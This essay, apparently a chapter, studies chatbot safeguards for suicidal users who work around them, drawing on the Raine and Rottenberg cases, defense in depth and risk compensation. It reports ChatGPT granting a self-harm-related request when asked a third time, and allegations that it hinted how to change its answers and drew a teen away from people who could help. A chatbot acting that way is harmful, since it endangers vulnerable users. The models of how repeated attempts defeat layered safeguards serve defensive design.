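# Designing AI safeguards for users who deliberately defeat them

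## When the person being protected works against the protection

People use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for help with problems ranging from homework to grief. Some of these users are thinking about suicide, so chatbot companies build in safeguards, which are technical or human measures meant to prevent harm or make it less severe. For example, a chatbot may decline to give dangerous information or point the user to a crisis line.

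Safety design in most fields assumes that the person being protected wants the protection, or at least does not resist it. But a user in a suicidal crisis may want exactly what a safeguard withholds and try several ways to get it. This is called circumvention, which means deliberate action by a user to get what a safeguard is meant to withhold.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for help with homework. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company responded in court in November. Both sides say Adam talked to the chatbot about suicide for months, but they disagree about how those conversations affected him.

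OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months and that he repeatedly bypassed its protections, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). In its filing, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, the company says Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It says he also told the chatbot, in his last weeks, that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. OpenAI concludes that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

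Adam's parents say that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and drew him away from the people who could have supported him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'*. They say a homework tool gradually became a confidant, the only one who seemed to understand him. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and the company never stopped the conversations. They also allege that ChatGPT itself indicated to him what would change its answers, according to the blog post *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025).

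Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. The company filed the full transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. The Washington Post, working from account data that the family's lawyers shared, counted 74 warnings against suicide, a figure repeated in The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. That is fewer than OpenAI's 100, but the two may have counted different things, since a suggestion to talk to a trusted person is not obviously a "warning". Lawyers were still filing suits against OpenAI over other users in October 2026, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families.

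The conflict between the two accounts matters less to a designer than to a court. Both could be true, since the same nine months of text can contain a hundred referrals to help and a good deal of harmful help. Even if OpenAI's version is right in every detail, it describes a system that reacted to signs of danger more than 100 times and a teenager who got past it anyway. Whatever that means for liability, the person in danger could defeat the safeguard at a time when there was plenty of evidence of the danger.

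### Four kinds of user

People can be harmed or cause harm with a product in different ways, and a safeguard that suits one case can be useless or harmful in another.

Some users make mistakes. They misread a reply, or mistype a word and get an answer to a question they didn't mean to ask. They want to be safe, so a clear warning or a request to confirm will usually be enough.

Other users misuse a chatbot through carelessness, without trying to defeat its safeguards. For example, they may let it settle a legal or medical question without looking at the notice that it can be wrong. A safeguard for these users has to either get their attention or work without it.

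Attackers want to use the product to hurt other people. They circumvent safeguards on purpose, and they may be patient and well funded. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and Gizmodo described its reports as focusing on scams, cyberattacks and government-linked influence campaigns.

Some people circumvent a protection against harm to themselves. Many of them are vulnerable users, meaning people whose age, illness or crisis raises the risk that using a product will harm them. Adam Raine was one, if OpenAI's account is right. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, may have been another. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared them with NPR, and Michigan Public published the story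 as *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line to her. It also twice refused a request connected with her death, but granted it when she asked a third time, which took no technical skill.

A user who works against their own protection can look just like an attacker, because both ask for something, are refused and try again. Companies may therefore be tempted to build one defense for both, and for a long time they focused on attackers. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while ChatGPT was growing more eager to converse in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

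The resemblance is misleading, though, mainly because the safeguards protect different people. Banning a fraudster protects the fraudster's victims, and the company can disregard the fraudster's disappointment, but banning a suicidal user locks out the possible victim. OpenAI's rules partly reflect this difference. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI explains that human reviewers handle cases of users planning to harm others, and can ban accounts and may involve the police. At that time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

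Suicidal intent is often ambivalent and can change within hours, whereas an attacker's aim tends to hold steady from one attempt to the next. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who founded a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts and who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, said she would ask such a patient what the thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came that morning and what had happened just before. Those questions make sense only if the thoughts come and go. Rottenberg herself had asked ChatGPT to help her build a healthier morning routine, and had told it that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery. OpenAI's filing describes a similar conflict. By the company's account, the boy who bypassed the protections was also crying out to people for help. Part of such a person wants the protection to work. A safeguard that only causes a delay may therefore be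 much more useful here than it would be against a fraud ring, which can come back tomorrow with the same plan.

Finally, driving the person away can do harm. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel unable to turn to each other with their struggles because they think they are a burden. Rottenberg hid the depth of her despair from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, but told a chatbot about it. In a case like hers, a curt refusal or a closed account might end the only conversation in which the person has been honest and seem to confirm that nobody wants to listen.

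Reiley draws nearly the opposite lesson. She believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's pain would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and her daughter might be alive. In their suit, the Raines likewise ask that ChatGPT automatically end conversations when methods of suicide or self-harm come up. These are serious objections to the idea that a chatbot should always keep talking. No single case can settle them, because the answer depends on whether people turn to a friend, a service with weaker protections, or nobody when the chatbot stops. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, suggested to NPR that a trained human might join the conversation.

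### How a chatbot produces a reply, and what can stop it

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on text. The function takes in the conversation so far, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds.

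The model's input is the whole conversation, or as much of it as the model can take in, so everything the user has typed slightly shifts the probabilities of its possible answers. No table fixes which answers are permitted or forbidden, so the same question can get a different answer two hours into a chat than it did at the start.

A model trained only to continue text may well continue a dangerous request as smoothly as a recipe. Refusal training teaches it to decline. Developers pair risky requests with the replies they want, or ask people to rate competing replies, and then adjust the model to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. For conversations about suicide, OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors to write some of the ideal replies and rate others. It says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy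 and steer the user toward help, which in the United States means the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which anyone can call or text.

A model doesn't have to refuse a request entirely. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions, in which the model answers as much as it safely can and leaves out the dangerous detail. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that by May 2026 the company was also training ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when interpreting a request that looks innocent.

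All of this makes a safe reply likely but not certain, because training only gives the model a tendency to reply safely, and the user's next message is one of the things that can weaken it.

That is the reason to add a classifier, a second model that learns from labeled examples to sort text into categories and takes no part in the conversation. According to an account reproduced by FlowingData (2023), OpenAI took this approach for ChatGPT, and from November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of text snippets, many of them horrifying, to an outsourcing firm in Kenya for labeling. A detector trained on such labels could catch violent, hateful or sexually abusive text before it reached the user. A typical classifier scores each message or reply, and the company chooses a threshold above which the system might block the reply, alert a human reviewer, or just record it.

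Because the classifier judges the text from outside, it may catch a reply that the user has coaxed out of the chatbot. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that the classifier had missed some content because it underestimated the severity. A flag also can't protect anyone until someone decides how to respond to it, which is the point of the Raines' complaint about the 200 flagged messages.

### How many people this concerns

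The best available estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), is that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

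A newer rate does not seem to exist. OpenAI's May 2026 post on sensitive conversations contains none, and NPR was still using 0.15% in August 2026. The number of users has grown, however. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it above 900 million a week in February. At 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimate may change materially as its methods improve. The estimate includes only people who show explicit signs of risk, and OpenAI's post has no figure for how many of them try to get around a safeguard, though even a small share could be a great many people.

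The second difficulty is that when so few users are at risk, most alarms can be false even if the classifier is rarely wrong. Among a million users, 1,500 (0.15%) would be at risk. If, for illustration, a classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not, so about seven in every eight alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the people in danger. OpenAI describes the same tradeoff and accepts some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

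So the response to a flag has to be tolerable for the many people who did not need it. Showing them a crisis line does little harm, but locking their accounts or calling their families does a lot. Experts do not always agree on a good reply, even to a real case. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, any two agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

A company can put several safeguards between a chatbot user and a hazard, such as the model's training, a classifier, a human reviewer and a message to a friend. Car makers, machine builders and public health officials have long experience with people who leave their seat belts unbuckled or take the guard off a saw, and some experience with people who mean to hurt themselves. The question is how a chatbot's safeguards should work when the user they protect is trying to get around them, and when losing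 contact with that user may be as dangerous as giving in.

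## Defense in depth and repeated attempts

Any safeguard can fail, so engineers often use several, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. They call this defense in depth, and each safeguard a layer. Dung and Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in planning against misuse.

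The engineers who developed defense in depth were mostly worried about things like burst pipes and tired operators. A user who wants to get past a refusal is a different problem because they can try again.

### From trenches to reactors

"Defense in depth" was originally a military term. In the First World War, the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who broke through the front line would face another line. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now uses the term officially, gives this account of its origin and traces its own use of the term to the Manhattan Project. In 1957 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached" (NRC, 2016). The term's meaning has varied since then,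 according to Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996) gives a more exact account, which distinguishes barriers from levels. Barriers are physical things that keep radioactive material in. In a water-cooled reactor, they are the fuel material itself, its metal cladding, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment structure.

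Levels are the measures that keep the barriers intact, and each one takes over when the one before it fails:

1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control systems and monitoring detect deviations and correct them.
3. Emergency systems control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Staff manage accidents that go beyond the plan.
5. Emergency services outside the plant limit the harm from a release.

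A chatbot's refusal is a bit like a barrier. Noticing that someone has been trying to get past it all week is more like a second layer of defense, and a company could easily build the refusal without the monitoring.

The group called the independence of the levels a key element, because a failure at one level should not spread to the next. A fire or flood can start an accident and also knock out the equipment for dealing with it, so engineers put backup systems in separate places and vary their designs so that they don't all share the same flaw. The group also said that having several layers does not justify running the plant without one of them, and that good accident management does not make up for bad design earlier on. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) applies defense in depth to small modular reactors.

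### Slices of cheese

The psychologist James Reason extended the idea from equipment to people and organizations. Larouzee and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020) that he was struggling with a book on human error in 1987 when his friend John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added holes to them.

Some holes in a system's defenses open at the moment of the accident, when an operator makes a mistake, but others have been there for years. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, called these older holes latent failures and traced them largely to designers and managers. One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. The crew had made mistakes, but they were also overworked and understaffed, and managers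 were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule.

Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air accident investigation bureau, later suggested comparing layers of defense to slices of Swiss cheese. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented the comparison to doctors in the *British Medical Journal*. The holes are weaknesses in each layer, and harm occurs when they line up.

The Swiss cheese model looks so simple that people may think they understand it better than they do. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 study by Thomas Perneger, who tested health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Most recognized a slice as a barrier and a hole as a failure, but only half understood that the arrow through the holes led to an accident. Most thought that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few thought adding a barrier would.

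Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objects that Reason's Swiss cheese model assumes that the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly by chance. Reason replied that he never intended the model as a scientific theory that an experiment could refute, and that practical usefulness mattered more. Larouzee and Le Coze mostly side with him, adding that critics focus on his simplified drawing from 2000 and neglect earlier versions. This is a fair defense of the model as a teaching aid, but Leveson's objection matters when someone uses it to estimate how safe a system is, and it matters even more when a person is looking for the holes.

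### What a layer is worth

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth" in computer security. Suppose that three layers stand between a user and a dangerous answer, and that each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the next no more likely, the chance that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

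Dung and Mai give the two extremes. Ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion. But if the ten always failed in the same cases, the system would fail 10% of the time, as often as a single layer.

Engineers multiply failure probabilities partly because this lets them claim more reliability than they could ever test. US aviation regulators require a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and nobody can run a test that long. As Downer explains in *When Failure is an Option* (2009), engineers instead measure the failure rates of individual components and multiply them, so the final figure depends on the components failing independently, which engineers have mostly assumed.

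The assumption can fail badly. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean, although it could fly fairly safely on one. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. But all four engines had flown into the same cloud of volcanic ash. The engines restarted when the plane descended below the cloud, and everyone survived. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, because both received a number too large to handle.

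In a common-cause failure, one weakness or event makes several layers fail together. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and that a fifth of each layer's misses have a cause that defeats all three. The shared cause lets through 2% of dangerous requests (0.2 × 0.1). Each layer misses another 8% for unrelated reasons, and all three do so together in about 0.05% of cases (0.08³). The total is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% for independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness.

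A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only from 2.05% to 2.00%. A fourth layer that missed half of all dangerous requests, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 1%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favor a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails when they do.

The 20% is only an illustration. The IAEA group listed common-cause effects among the things that are hard to quantify, even in nuclear plants. For AI, there is some reason to expect substantial overlap. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write many versions of one program separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents using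 23 models, and again found substantial common failure. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A chatbot and the classifier that checks its replies may therefore overlook the same things, though only measurements on real chatbots, which come later, can show how often.

Using different designs helps, but the designs still don't fail fully independently. Downer describes experiments in which varied designs were safer than identical copies but less safe than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. One reason is that designers tend to share assumptions about what is normal. A 20-pound swan will strain any engine designed with 4-pound birds in mind, however different the engines are otherwise.

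### A user who keeps trying

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defense for general-purpose AI, but warns that defense in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own because such methods focus on preventing accidents. Deliberate circumvention differs from an accident partly because it can involve many attempts.

If each attempt has a chance q of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with independent layers and 87% with the shared weakness. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for months could plausibly make 100 attempts.

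The calculation assumes that nobody intervenes during those 100 attempts. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a chance d of being noticed and leading to effective help. Each attempt then succeeds with probability q or leads to help with probability (1 − q)d. Otherwise, the user tries again with the same odds. Only success or help ends the series, so the chance that it ends in success is q / (q + (1 − q)d). If d is 5%, this is about 2% with independent layers and 30% with the shared weakness.

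| | Independent layers | A fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| At least one of 100 attempts succeeds | 10% | 87% |
| An attempt succeeds before someone notices and helps | 2% | 30% |

Each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed, so the chance of detection grows as failures accumulate. With the shared weakness, the series ends after about 14 attempts on average.

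If the company has the shared weakness and can make only one improvement, getting better at noticing attempts can help much more than adding a fourth layer like the others. The fourth layer would reduce the chance of success before help from 29.5% to 29.0%. Doubling the chance of noticing an attempt, from 5% to 10%, would reduce it to about 17%.

A fourth layer that missed 10% of requests for entirely unrelated reasons would work even better, bringing the figure down to about 4%. But such a layer is hard to build, while the company already has the failed attempts in its records.

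Flags that lead to no effective help, like those the Raines describe, leave d at zero. Raising d also causes more false alarms, a tradeoff covered in a later section.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

Attempts by one person are not like throws of a die, partly because users differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose that half of them could never get through and the other half had a 4.1% chance each time. The average per attempt would still be 2.05%, but only about 49% of users would succeed within 100 attempts, instead of the 87% expected if everyone had the same chance. So the simple formula overestimates how many users will succeed if success depends more on who is asking than on luck.

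However, a refusal may show a user what to change, making later attempts more likely to succeed. If the chance of success rose steadily from 0.1% on the first attempt to 2% on the hundredth, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%, compared with about 10% if it stayed at 0.1%. The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that it is harder to protect against intelligent people than against random hazards and errors, because people may think of something that the designers did not. A company that tests its layers on a fixed set of requests is testing them against something closer to random hazards.

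Noticing may not be independent from one attempt to the next either. If the 5% meant that reviewers always recognized the same one user in twenty and never the others, then with the shared weakness about 83% of users would still succeed within 100 attempts, and noticing would barely help. This could happen if a monitor looked for only one way of expressing distress. But a monitor that considers the whole history might do better than the formula predicts, because ten refused requests in a row are stronger evidence than one.

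The formula also leaves out the chance that the suicidal intent passes and the person stops. If each failed attempt had a 5% chance of ending that way, on top of the 5% chance of help, the chance of success with the shared weakness would fall from 30% to about 18%. Bunn writes that a security system must detect, delay and defeat attackers. Detection and delay carry over quite well to a suicidal user, but instead of defeating the person, the system has to get them help.

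### How layers can make things worse

One old criticism is that layers hide each other's failures. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), observed that when defenses back each other up, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect. If someone skips a precaution to save money and nothing bad happens, people keep skipping it. He expected defenses to decay this way wherever the pressure to save money dominates. In his view, disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl happened because many people were drifting toward the limits of safe operation at once, not because independent failures happened to coincide. Reason likewise warned that elaborate defenses make a system harder to understand for the people who control it.

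Something similar could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose an update makes the model worse at refusing, but the classifier catches most of the bad replies. The number of harmful replies that reach users barely changes, so a company that counts only those would not find out that it has lost most of a layer of defense.

The remedy is to look for failures that did no harm. The IAEA group called these accident precursors, meaning faults or errors that could have led to an accident if something else had also gone wrong. It singled out events that could affect more than one level, and insisted that defense in depth is no substitute for finding root causes. Rasmussen proposed making the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them. For a chatbot, that would mean recording which layer stopped each attempt and treating a reply that only the last layer caught as a near miss.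 This answers the objection well, as long as someone reviews the records.

Another criticism is that extra layers add complexity. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the Space Shuttle's many backups made it unpredictable even to its designers. Downer gives an example in which adding backups raises the risk. A plane can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of the engines that fail explodes and destroys the plane. With four engines instead of two, it is much less likely that all of them fail, but more likely that at least one explodes. The total risk of losing the plane is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four.

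A chatbot layer can cause harm too, because each added classifier may cut off someone who was asking for help. But the example depends on its invented numbers. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that an earlier critic overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, and Downer still considers it an effective engineering tool. The sensible course is to weigh the harm a layer would cause against the harm it would prevent before adding it.

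The political scientist Scott Sagan had argued earlier, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), that more guards at a nuclear site might make it less secure. A larger force is more likely to include a traitor. Guards may also slack off because they expect their colleagues to do the work, and the extra protection may encourage everyone to take more risks.

Bunn replied that the conclusion depends on how strong these effects are, which nobody had measured. In Sagan's model of slacking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed the assumption so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, and the force quickly became almost 100% effective as guards were added. He suggested settling the matter with data from mock attacks. *How a System Backfires*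 (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a simulation that supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation also depends on what its author assumes about people.

In practice, people do rely on backups. NASA knew that the rubber O-rings on the Space Shuttle's boosters were a problem, but each ring had a second one behind it, and no failure had breached both until *Challenger* was lost in 1986. US regulators let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running with a known safety problem because they reasoned that an accident was unlikely or that a backup would probably handle one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato’s Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*, that reasoning would have been sound with only one such problem, but the plant had two.

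At a chatbot company, the people who train the model might tolerate a weakness because they know a classifier will check the replies. The people who run the classifier might choose a lenient threshold because they expect the model to refuse. Each decision could look reasonable to the people who made it. To catch this mutual reliance, the company would have to test each layer with the others switched off, then test them all together, and put someone in charge of the combined result.

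## Risk compensation: whether protection makes people take more risk

Risk compensation is riskier behavior in response to a protection, which cancels some or all of the protection's benefit. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Staff who run a safeguard may take less care when they know there is a backup, and the people it protects may do the same. If chatbot users behaved this way, each safeguard a company added might make them a little more careless about what they confide or believe.

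Researchers have argued about risk compensation since the 1970s, mostly using data on cars. Most accept that people sometimes compensate, but they disagree about how much.

### Peltzman and Wilde

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied American road deaths from 1947 to 1972. In the 1960s the federal government had begun to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. Peltzman used the trend before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and compared the prediction with the actual number of deaths. According to a research review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, he concluded that the rules had not lowered the death rate. Some of the deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and crashes that only damaged property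 had become more common.

Peltzman's explanation was that drivers trade safety for other things they want, such as arriving sooner or, for some, the enjoyment of speed. He called this driving intensity, and more of it means a higher chance of dying. A seat belt reduces that danger because a crash at any given speed is less likely to kill. People usually do more of something they want when it becomes less dangerous, so drivers speed up. They may still end up safer than they were, though less safe than the engineers predicted. The model doesn't specify how much of the benefit they give up. In the monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", a much milder claim than that the rules achieved nothing.

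The psychologist Gerald Wilde expected people to use up practically all of the benefit of a safety device, while Peltzman's model allows them to use up any amount. In Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people compare the risk they feel with the amount they are willing to accept, which he called their target risk, and adjust their behavior until the two match. If a seat belt makes drivers feel less risk than their target, they take more risks until they are back at it. The theory therefore implies that no device can lower the accident rate for long, and that only a change in the target can, for example through rewards for drivers who have not crashed.

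Suppose a device cuts the chance of injury in a crash by 25%, and drivers respond in a way that causes 8% more crashes. Injuries fall to 0.75 × 1.08 = 0.81 of their old level, a drop of 19% instead of 25%. The extra crashes cancel about a quarter of the benefit. To cancel all of it, crashes would have to rise by a third, since 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1.

The device doesn't protect pedestrians, so they face the whole 8% increase. This is why so many studies count pedestrian and cyclist deaths. A driver's seat belt can't save people outside the car, so if more of them die after a seat belt law, drivers may have become less careful.

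Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at once, then returned to their earlier levels within about a year as drivers got used to the change. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel in danger. But the switch gave nobody any new protection, so it is weak evidence about seat belts. Critics also complain that Wilde never explained how to measure target risk. Without a measurement, defenders of the theory can explain any lasting fall in accidents by supposing that the target changed.

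The theory has some experimental support. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes found that people in a simulation more than made up for a change in risk on some driving behaviors, though a simulation is an easier test of the theory than real roads.

### Seat belts

Later studies of Peltzman's question differed on how much drivers compensate. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) used data up to 1981 and accounted for more influences, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. It found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Crandall and Graham wrote that the engineering effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses". *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little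 or no compensation. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a good deal of compensation but could not measure it precisely.

The findings vary so much partly because it is hard to isolate one cause in a single country's history. Many other things changed on American roads over those decades, and the result depends on which of them the researcher accounts for.

Seat belt laws offer a better test because places adopted them at different times. Early results still tended to support risk compensation. After Britain's law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about blaming drivers for the increase. Several American studies found a similar pattern.

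People are more likely to wear seat belts where driving is dangerous, so a researcher who simply compares belt use with deaths may find that the two rise together and wrongly conclude that belts cause reckless driving. Cohen and Einav identified this problem in some studies of risk compensation in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). Using US data from 1983 to 1997, they isolated the changes in belt use that resulted from changes in the law, which are much less likely to reflect how dangerous the roads were. They found that belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. When they did not isolate these changes, they could reproduce some of the earlier findings of compensation.

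Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated those results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. The main estimates again show no effect on deaths among people outside cars, although a few versions of the analysis, mostly those that give populous states more weight, show an increase.

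A finding of no significant effect doesn't rule out a small one. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and about 5,000 outside them, so a rise of a few percent in deaths outside cars would be hard to detect. It would also be small compared with the number of lives saved.

Experiments on individual drivers have found risk compensation. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts around a track, and those who started without a belt drove faster once they put one on. In the Netherlands, Janssen asked drivers who normally went without belts to wear them on a freeway, and they drove faster too. One of the go-kart experimenters, writing in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, is convinced that risk compensation is real but says it does not cancel the benefits of protection.

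### Brakes and warning systems

Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Engineers expected them to prevent many crashes. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's theory by randomly assigning taxi drivers in Munich to cabs with or without these brakes. Without random assignment, cautious drivers might have chosen the safer cabs.

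The cabs with antilock brakes crashed about as often as the others. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more near misses, according to Vrolix. In a separate study of taxis in Oslo, drivers with antilock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car ahead, while drivers without them stayed 2.8 seconds behind.

This is about the best evidence Wilde has, but equal crash rates can have causes other than careless driving. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. They were probably hit more often because a car that stops quickly is easy to hit if the driver behind has ordinary brakes. Another American study found fewer deaths among people outside cars with antilock brakes and more among people inside them, the reverse of the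 pattern Peltzman reported.

Drivers may also compensate more for better brakes than for belts and airbags because they feel the difference every time they stop, whereas an airbag does nothing noticeable until a crash. In Oslo, too, drivers compensated more for antilock brakes than for airbags. This could explain a good part of the disagreement between the studies.

The average can also hide large differences between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched every speeding ticket that the Israeli police recorded in 2018 with 6,318 models of car, covering 2.6 million vehicles. Some models had systems that warn the driver about drifting out of a lane, getting too close to the car ahead or approaching a pedestrian. Models with these systems got roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, other things being equal.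 But when the researchers used parking tickets as a sign of how readily a model's drivers break rules, they found the link only among models whose drivers had collected such tickets.

The study compares car models rather than drivers, and people who like to speed may buy better-equipped cars. Still, it suggests that a safeguard could change the behavior of a reckless minority without affecting most people. People with strong incentives to take risks may also respond to added protection by taking more. Racing drivers, for example, have strong reasons to turn extra safety into speed, and *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

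### Helmets and masks

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), 80 people played a computer game in which each button press inflated a balloon and earned them pretend money, which they lost if the balloon burst. They all wore what they thought was an eye tracker, attached to a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for the rest. The helmet group pressed the button about 40 times per balloon that didn't burst, and the cap group about 31 times.

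A helmet can't protect anyone from losing pretend money, so the wearers were not making the kind of sensible trade Peltzman described. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought safety to mind without the wearers noticing. This was one small experiment, but if the effect held outside the laboratory, a safeguard against one danger could make people bolder about others.

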